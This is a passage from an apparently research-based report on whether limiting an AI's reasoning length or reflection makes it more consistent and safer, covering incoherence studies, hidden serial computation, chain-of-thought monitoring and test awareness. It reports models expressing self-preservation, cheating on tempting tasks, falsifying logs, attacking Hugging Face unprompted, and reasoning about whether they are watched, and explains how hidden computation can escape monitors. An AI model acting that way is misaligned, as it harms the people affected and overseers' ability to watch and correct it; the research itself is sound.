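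There were 54 runs. Each model had three runs with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better. The usual cap was 20 versions. The table shows how many runs ended with the model declaring itself finished, and the average version number at which runs ended.

| Model | Finished | Average last version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
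| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |

Both Claude models always declared themselves finished, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 versions to see whether it would declare itself finished after the cap, but it never did. The prompt stayed between about 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but around 30% of its distinct words were new in each version. Between versions 49 and 50, for instance, "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering", a change GPT-4o described as a significant improvement.

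Stroganov then tested some of the changes from the runs aimed at self-improvement. For each change, the model answered the same question under the old and new prompts, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced each. Stroganov counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

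GPT-4o's prompt kept changing, but none of the 20 comparisons showed a difference in its answers, so a tighter cap on rounds would have saved computation with little loss in quality. GPT-5.1's new prompt won three comparisons and lost eight, with seven showing no difference, so extra rounds may have made that model's answers worse.

Claude Opus 4.5's new prompts won seven of ten comparisons and lost one, but most of the wins came from its first change. The two Claude models together made only three later changes in these runs. Of the six comparisons that tested those changes, two showed improvement, two showed a decline and two showed no difference, so the models may have lost little by stopping early. Even a first prompt didn't reliably help, beating no prompt in only nine of 16 comparisons across the five models.

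Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 4%. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and explanations from the runs aimed at improvement and found no case where a model considered that a good test result might be luck.

The assigned goal also affected whether some models stopped. Models declared themselves finished in 15 of the 18 runs with no goal, but in only 7 of the 18 runs aimed at improvement. Grok-4 never declared itself finished when it was trying to improve, but always did in the other two settings. A model that stops reliably on one task may therefore not stop on another.

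Each model had only three runs per goal, so one different result would change a rate by 33 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and the models' providers may have added hidden instructions that influenced the results. The comparisons used each model as its own judge, so they can't show whether the prompts were better by an outside standard.

Gemini 3 Pro never settled when it was trying to make itself happier. In one run, it gave itself a series of identities and returned to several of them every few versions. One was the Weaver, which found joy in tying threads together. The model replaced it with the Gardener, reasoning that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and later replaced the Gardener too. Version 19 was the Weaver again and version 20 was the Gardener, so lowering the cap on versions by one would have left the model with a different identity.

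## Whether longer reasoning makes behaviour less consistent

A model that answers the same question several times from scratch may give different answers. If its answers differ more when it reasons for longer, an owner who wants predictable behaviour has a reason to limit how long it reasons.

### Bias and variance

Suppose two assistants answer the same set of questions about train times many times, and both are wrong 20% of the time. The first always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, while the second has a one-in-five chance of getting any given question wrong each time.

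If each attempt at a question scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the average score p is the share of attempts that are right. The squared bias, (1 − p)², is the squared distance between p and a perfect score of 1. The variance, p(1 − p), is the average squared distance between each score and p. The two add up to 1 − p, the error rate.

*The Hot Mess of AI* calculates error-incoherence by dividing the total variance over a set of questions by the total error. The table gives the result for both assistants and for an improved version of the second.

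| Assistant | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same fifth | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails any question 1 time in 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Fails any question 1 time in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The measure describes what kind of errors an assistant makes, regardless of how many. The improved assistant gives far steadier answers than the second one, but it scores as more incoherent because almost none of its few errors are systematic.

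### The Hot Mess experiments

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question or task at least 30 times.

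On the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 attempts used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three attempts per set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples. On the software tasks, the researchers scored each attempt by which tests the code passed. Open-ended safety questions have no agreed right answer, so the researchers measured only how much the answers differed in meaning.

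They then sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. In every setting, error-incoherence or variance rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate. Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt at one question about disconnection.

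Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest. In a separate test, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Their incoherence rose with each step, and making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance.

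### Long attempts and large budgets

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain both the length and the inconsistency. To control for this, the researchers divided each model's attempts at the same question into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer attempts were much more incoherent (less alike) on both GPQA and SWE-bench, though accuracy was similar in the two halves.

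The researchers also varied the reasoning budget. On GPQA, a larger budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model tested except Sonnet 4. This is the more relevant result for a cap, because an owner can set a budget but can't choose which attempts run long.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. The travel assistant plans the same trip 100 times. In 60 attempts it finds a direct train immediately, writes 500 tokens and proposes that train. In the other 40 it misses the train, writes 3,000 tokens and proposes one of four indirect routes. Missing the train made those 40 attempts both longer and less consistent, so the length didn't cause the inconsistency.

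A cap of 1,000 tokens would leave the 60 short attempts unchanged and interrupt the other 40 while the assistant was still comparing routes. It might then choose whichever route it had looked at last, which could make the plans vary even more, or it might always choose the most familiar one. The uncapped attempts don't show which would happen. A larger budget might give the assistant time to go back and find the direct train. *The Hot Mess of AI* suggests that larger budgets help because they allow better backtracking and error correction, but the companies don't publish how their budget settings work.

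*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the split at the median. Short arguments may plausibly support only one answer to a question, while long arguments can support several. Long attempts would then vary more, whichever model made them. A cap could then make answers more alike, but the model would become consistently wrong if the right answer needed a long argument.

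Long reasoning can still be a useful warning that an answer is wrong. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared two small models' right and wrong answers to the same mathematics problems and found that the wrong ones were more than 5,000 tokens longer on average. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a confidence score based on length ranked a right answer above a wrong one 84% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, depending on the model, but it worked less well on problems from other sources. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusually long reasoning signalled failure in DeepSeek-R1 but hardly at all in Qwen3-30B-Thinking. If an owner knows that an agent's long attempts often fail, they can check or rerun those attempts without capping the length of its reasoning.

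### Disputes over the measure

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues reanalysed the Hot Mess data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). For multiple-choice questions, the original analysis uses a logarithmic error instead of the squared error in the table above. With the logarithmic error, a question scores close to 1 whenever the model's most common answer is right, however rarely the model gives another. In an invented example with nine attempts at a question, a model that is right eight times scores 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125.

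As models become more accurate, they repeat the same wrong answer on fewer questions, so the score can rise even if they change their answers less often. Graham and colleagues therefore tried four other measures, including how often two attempts at a question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families. This is strong evidence against the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard questions.

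It weakens the finding about length much less. Accuracy is lower on questions that take longer, which should tend to lower the score, yet the score rose. In the median split, accuracy was about the same in both halves. But the reanalysis covers only model size, so the comparison of long and short attempts is still worth repeating with the simpler measures.

Varied answers needn't be a fault, either. A question may be ambiguous, or the model may have no preference between the options. An assistant that sometimes proposes Porto and sometimes the Algarve isn't contradicting itself if the traveller would enjoy both equally. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations, and let models answer in their own words. Over 20 attempts per question, 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of about 1.06 incompatible positions. Most of these models had their reasoning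 switched off or set low, so the result shows that models can answer consistently with little reasoning, but doesn't show the effect of more reasoning.

In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects to the paper's use of the word "incoherence", because a model with tiny bias and slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never fails. RobertM also disputes the inference that when much more capable future systems fail, their failures will look like accidents rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal. One of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the team revised its online summary. A commenter on the post points out that the best strategy in some games, such as matching pennies, is random, so perfect play can also have high variance.

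### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The models almost always answered "two" when they reasoned little or not at all. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer, and its written reasoning repeatedly referred to the irrelevant numbers.

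The experiments varied reasoning length in two ways. One set-up asked for different amounts of reasoning, and the other ranked five ordinary attempts at each question by length. Claude Opus 4 got worse at counting fruit with longer reasoning in both set-ups, so a cap might well help it there. But on logic puzzles, the set-ups gave opposite results for some models. Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini solved more puzzles when asked to reason for longer, but among ordinary attempts at the same puzzle, the longer ones were less accurate. The Hot Mess results show the same contrast between chosen and natural length, but for consistency rather than accuracy.

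The declines appeared on tasks the researchers had built to find them, and standard arithmetic tests showed none. But one decline concerned safety, with Claude Sonnet 4 expressing a wish for self-preservation more often when it reasoned longer.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) also assigned the amount of reasoning. Models recognised that a question had no determinate answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, and 62.1% of the time when instructed to deliberate most. On control questions, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. A short limit may therefore suit an assistant whose main job is to notice when a request, such as one for "the best town in Portugal", can't be settled.

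Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made three small models reason for longer by replacing the end marker with the word "Wait" each time a model tried to stop. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on each of three sets of mathematics problems.

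For the smallest model, they also found that the final answers spread more widely with each added "Wait". They argue that the early improvement may come from this spread. If a model's usual answer is wrong, a little variation lets it reach the right answer more often, but too much makes right answers rare. This is direct evidence that added reasoning can make answers less consistent, but only when a model is forced to continue past its usual stopping point. A limit set above that point would prevent this kind of overrun and have no other effect.

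### Results from newer models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models reliably answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four similar versions. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four attempts each, so one wrong answer in 16 attempts counts as a failure.

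More reasoning raised this score for most models. Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 63.1% at low effort to 80.5% at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at its highest setting. Nearly every model could already get at least one attempt in a family right at low effort, so the extra reasoning mainly helped models succeed more reliably. Some models, including Gemini 4 Neon, showed no measurable gain. Gemini 4 Carbon improved by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only three on tasks that depend on seeing details in a picture.

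The score reflects accuracy as well as consistency, because a question that a model always gets wrong also lowers it. On average, such questions accounted for about half of the shortfall, and varying results accounted for the other half. Even so, the large gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that a tighter budget makes current models more dependable in general.

Other recent studies are smaller and disagree with one another. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 needed 16 corrective prompts over 18 programming runs at one effort level and three at the next level up. *Reveree* (2026) tested models on tasks that involve working out what a compiled program does. An Opus model's score fell from 0.517 to 0.448 as effort rose, while two OpenAI systems did best at their highest setting. Rabanser and colleagues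 found reasoning models more reliable overall than other models, but not significantly more consistent on simulated customer-service tasks.

Reasoning effort also had little effect on consistency where there was no single right answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated identical requests for product recommendations to two models. Only 50% to 61% of all the items across two lists appeared on both, and raising the effort from low to high hardly changed this.

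Changing the budget can also change which tasks fail. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared effort levels in eight models and found that at higher effort the models solved additional tasks but failed some they had solved at lower effort. Each model was run only once per setting, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, an owner who raises or lowers the budget should retest the trips that used to work.

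### Averaging several attempts

Combining separate attempts, called ensembling, can reduce variance without changing how long the model reasons. *The Hot Mess of AI* tested this with o4-mini, which answered each GPQA question 320 times and gave a probability for each option. The researchers averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 attempts. As expected from theory, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of attempts in a group, and the bias stayed the same.

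For the assistant that fails each question one time in five, averaging the scores of four attempts cuts the variance from 0.16 to 0.04. The squared bias stays at 0.04, so error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With 16 attempts, the variance is 0.01 and error-incoherence is 0.2. Averaging doesn't change the results for the assistant that always fails the same questions, because its score on each question is the same in every attempt.

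If the assistant has to give one answer, it can make several attempts and take a majority vote. When each attempt is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a vote among five attempts is right 94% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues compared voting with one long chain of reasoning that used the same total number of tokens. With 16,000 tokens, voting was up to 22% more accurate.

Voting works only while the attempts are still drafts. The travel assistant can write five itineraries and choose the most common one, but it has to do this before it buys a non-refundable ticket. When each action changes what the agent faces next, it would have to vote before every important step.

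### Length and reflection

Most of these experiments measure only length, or vary only the amount of reasoning. A long chain of thought may contain no reasoning about the model's own reasoning, as when the travel assistant lists forty trains. The "Wait" experiments probably add both text and reflection, because the word prompts the model to reconsider, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

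*First Try Matters* (2025) comes closer by dividing each chain at the first candidate answer and treating what follows as reflection. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so limiting reflection might save a lot of computation with a small loss of accuracy.

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) separately measured how long ten models reasoned and how much they reviewed earlier steps. Longer reasoning and more review were each associated with lower accuracy. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted errors better than either measure. Deleting those lines from the text improved accuracy, which suggests that a failed idea continues to mislead the model after the model abandons it. If so, removing abandoned lines could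 help more than shortening the whole chain.

Both studies concern accuracy. *The Hot Mess of AI* checks consistency only roughly, by comparing it with how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" relative to the length of their reasoning. More frequent use went with higher error-incoherence on MMLU but had no clear relation to it on GPQA. None of these studies tested what a cap on meta levels does. To test that, an experimenter would have to stop a model from questioning its own steps, let it reason for as long as before, and compare repeated attempts.

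## Reasoning that continues when visible steps are cut

A cap on the chain of thought shortens what a model writes but barely changes the computation in the model's layers before each token. The travel assistant still does some planning when it may write only one line before it answers, but its owner can read less of that planning.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

A transformer can do many computations in parallel. The travel assistant can compare forty hotels while it produces one token, because no comparison depends on another. A journey with forty connections is harder, because the right train from the second station depends on when the first train arrives. The assistant has to work out the connections in order, and a single pass through its layers allows only a limited number of such steps.

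When the model produces a token, it can look up what its layers computed for earlier tokens, but it can use each result only in a higher layer. Any chain of hidden computation therefore ends at the top layer, however long the text is, and the model can carry the result back to the bottom layer only by writing a token.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use complexity theory to argue that this limit matters. A computer can quickly solve some problems step by step that, under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of low depth and reasonable size can solve. One such problem is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over many steps when outcomes are uncertain. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't show whether the assistant needs to write anything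 down to plan a week in Portugal.

### Counting the hidden steps

Opaque serial depth is the longest path of computation between readable points. To measure it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the network into simple operations that take at most two numbers each, such as an addition or a multiplication. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding eight hotel prices takes three steps, because the first turns eight prices into four sums, the second turns four into two, and the third gives the total. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

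The formal definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network without being vastly larger than it. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the right output for every possible input could count as a very shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a circuit they know works, which gives an upper bound on the true depth.

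The calculation for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, treats the prompt and every written token as readable. In 52 of the model's 62 blocks of layers, each token can draw on only a short stretch of the preceding text, while in the other ten it can draw on all T tokens.

| Part of the network | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|
| Reading in the latest token | 19 |
| 52 blocks with a short view | 52 × 185 = 9,620 |
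| 10 blocks with a full view | 10 × (165 + 2 log₂ T) = 1,650 + 20 log₂ T |
| Producing the next token | 33 |
| Total | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T |

At 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17 and the bound is 11,662 steps. Halving the text reduces log₂ T to 16 and lowers the bound by 20 steps. Cutting the text to 1,024 tokens removes more than 99% of it but lowers the bound by only 140 steps, or about 1.2%.

Capping the length of a model's written reasoning reduces the total amount of serial reasoning it can do. A model that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out a calculation of up to about 117 million serial steps, with a readable token at least every 11,662 steps. A cap of 5,000 tokens halves both the total and the number of points where an observer can check what the model is doing, but the hidden stretch between neighbouring points stays about as long.

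The bound describes the model's capacity, and most of the steps are routine arithmetic rather than anything like a thought. It also depends on what counts as one step. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they allow more complicated steps and run more of them in parallel. Depths can therefore be compared only if they were calculated with the same method.

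### Designs with longer hidden paths

The bound stays nearly flat in an ordinary transformer because the model turns its result into text after every pass. Other designs carry internal states forward instead. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and R is the number of reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

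| Design | What it carries forward | How the bound grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | An internal state, from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | Its last internal state, in place of a written token | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored internal states | No limit from L, T and D |

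With a latent chain of thought, 1,000 reasoning steps make the hidden path about 1,000 times as long as one pass. A cap on steps would work differently there, because halving the steps would roughly halve the hidden computation. The owner would still have nothing to read until the answer appeared.

Diffusion models are harder to classify. Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them repeatedly. Between revisions, it carries forward the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the tokens it considers possible there. Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculate the model's opaque serial depth in two ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). If the blends are unreadable, all 48 possible revisions form one hidden path of 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the figure for the matching Gemma 4 model. If the blends are readable,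 the path is 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. In practice, the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is about three times too high for ordinary use.

To find out which figure fits better, Engels and colleagues restricted each blend to tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science questions, so it didn't seem to need the rest of the blend. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at the same position or nearby. These results support the lower figure for this model, but Engels and colleagues warn that different training could make such blends much harder to read.

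The final text may also omit reasoning that was readable in the model's intermediate states. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" instead of a final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it, so the finished answer didn't show that step.

A design's effect on depth can also be hard to guess without calculating it. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a much lower depth for one such design than for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that these models are probably shallower than models that use all their parameters. But their test design had 28 layers, compared with 48 in Gemma 3 12B. Engels and colleagues found the opposite in the Gemma 4 family, with a bound of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger model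 that uses all its parameters.

### Redwood's stricter definition

Engels and colleagues could run their test only because DiffusionGemma already existed. A developer deciding what to build needs a rule that works before training. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first proposed one in September 2026. They count a point in the computation as readable if it meets three conditions:

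- The model first learned to produce outputs at that point by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer hasn't added outputs that have no such origin.
- The developer hasn't changed the model so that it treats the outputs as some other kind of data.

They call the longest path between such points NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

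L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the layers doubles this, while halving the text lowers it by 60.

The Redwood rule depends on a model's design and training method, so its result is easy to calculate in advance and doesn't change with ordinary further training. For the same reason, a model whose chain of thought has become garbled still counts as having readable steps. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend using the rule alongside direct tests of how well observers can follow a model. They also count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because its blends don't meet their conditions, and they doubt that methods for reading internal states will keep working as models grow. The rule is more useful to a developer choosing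 between designs, while the experiments by Engels and colleagues are better evidence for an owner who already uses DiffusionGemma.

The measure can also be too high. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 steps come from a repeated adjustment that keeps certain numbers in balance. Each adjustment involves only 16 numbers and nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain any serious reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, but a small one compared with the jump in depth that a latent chain of thought would cause. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and they estimate that further growth of ordinary transformers would double the depth only every three or four years.

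### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Running all its layers twice doubles its depth. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI used this technique, also called recurrent depth, in its new model Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

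OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This rules out a long latent chain of thought, which would have raised the depth far more. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so his statement can't be converted into a figure. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues think that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more about the design later.

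Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers do, but doesn't in itself suppress the chain of thought. A looped model may need to write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model without loops. On this view, a limit on depth would be more useful than a rule against looping, because it applies however the developer achieves that depth.

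Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report NLS depth. If a model's design is secret, they suggest reporting its depth as a multiple of the depth of a model with a public design, using the same method to measure both. Pachocki's statement takes this form, except that it compares the model with another whose design is also secret. In a 2025 position paper, Pachocki and others asked developers to report how well observers can monitor their models. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The two kinds of report would complement each other, since depth indicates what a model could do without writing, and monitoring tests indicate what an observer can find out in practice.

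### What models can do without writing

Depth is a poor guide to ability because a model can learn to use the same number of steps better. It is more direct to make a model answer at once and see which problems it solves. OpenAI tested Astra this way and found that it could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this included tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot put its working into the answer instead. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off Astra's reasoning completely.

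*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of problems from *Think Fast*, a 2026 study by Gould and others. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved without a chain of thought in six of the sets.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of linked lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
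| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

The lookups are the clearest test of serial reasoning, because the model needs each result to find the next. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. An assistant with that ability might well trace a journey with several connections before writing anything. The low scores on Sudoku and KenKen show that the ability is still uneven.

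The study also estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. The standard method gives three minutes for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 hours for Astra. The uncertainty on Astra's estimate has almost no upper limit, because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail.

To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This brought the estimate down to 19 minutes, with a range of eight minutes to an hour. Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered gave about nine minutes. A commenter on the study objected that Astra might solve some tasks longer than two hours, so the top of the range depends heavily on the assumption. The commenter preferred to conclude only that the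 horizon is probably above eight minutes.

Even eight minutes would be a large increase over GPT-5.5, and it would affect what a cap on written reasoning does. A person might take five minutes to plan a day trip to Sintra. If Astra can do that without writing anything, a strict cap would remove the explanation of how it reached its plan but leave the plan much the same. For a three-week trip with a dozen connections, the same cap would probably make the plan worse too.

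### How reasoning length affects monitoring

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and others, measures how much an observer can learn in this way. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

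- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

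The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that monitors do much better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone. They also note that a smaller model run at higher reasoning effort can match the ability of a larger model run at low effort. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation overall.

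The depth calculations suggest another advantage of the smaller model. The bound for Gemma 3 4B is 6,206 steps, about half that for Gemma 3 27B, so it can do less between tokens, and it also writes more tokens. An owner who caps the length of reasoning to save money and compensates with a larger model loses both advantages. Larger reasoning budgets also slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models in the Hot Mess experiments, so consistency and monitoring may both favour allowing longer reasoning.

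Longer text isn't always necessary for good monitoring. DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 in every test that Engels and colleagues ran, yet it was about as easy to monitor. They couldn't set the two models' reasoning to the same length, so it's unclear whether DiffusionGemma would have done better with more text.

OpenAI ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at several effort settings. Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the overall difference to Astra's shorter chains, which often leave out the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes almost empty. At medium effort, Astra writes much less than GPT-5.6 Sol and scores lower on almost every test. An owner who switches the travel assistant to Astra and leaves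 the setting at medium may therefore lose much of the readable reasoning without tightening any cap.

Raising the reasoning effort would recover only part of the lost monitorability. In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains of thought were as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of these, a patient's opinion in the prompt affected Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion. Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better with Astra. Across all the tests, however, a monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

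## The case for and against a cap as a safety measure

The case for limiting an agent's reflection to make it safer rests on four premises:

1. Some dangerous conduct requires the agent to reason about itself, for example about whether anyone is watching it.
2. A designer can specify a cap on that reasoning and enforce it.
3. A capped agent is easier to predict.
4. The loss in ability is small enough to accept.

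The argument needs all four premises. A cap prevents nothing if nobody can enforce it, and an owner will soon remove it if it ruins the agent's work. Various researchers support individual premises, mostly without proposing a cap on reflective depth. No study has capped reflective depth itself in a language model and measured whether the model became safer. The evidence comes from related experiments on test awareness, reasoning length and teams of agents.

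### Reasoning about being in a test

An agent that misbehaves only when nobody will catch it needs some idea of who is watching. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. They consider it harmless in itself but a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, and this second claim is the best support for the first premise.

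Recent models often metagame in tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网. Metagaming seems much rarer in ordinary use. When OpenAI sampled traffic from earlier models, it confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns.

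It is less clear how much these thoughts change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions.

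A small experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

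Anthropic's audits linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

OpenAI's training records show that metagaming can increase without a net increase in bad conduct. While the reasoning model o3 was learning to solve harder problems, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one scenario, the model answers a private survey about upgrades it might receive and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned about oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

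In two other scenarios, both rates changed between that stage and release, in the same direction:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
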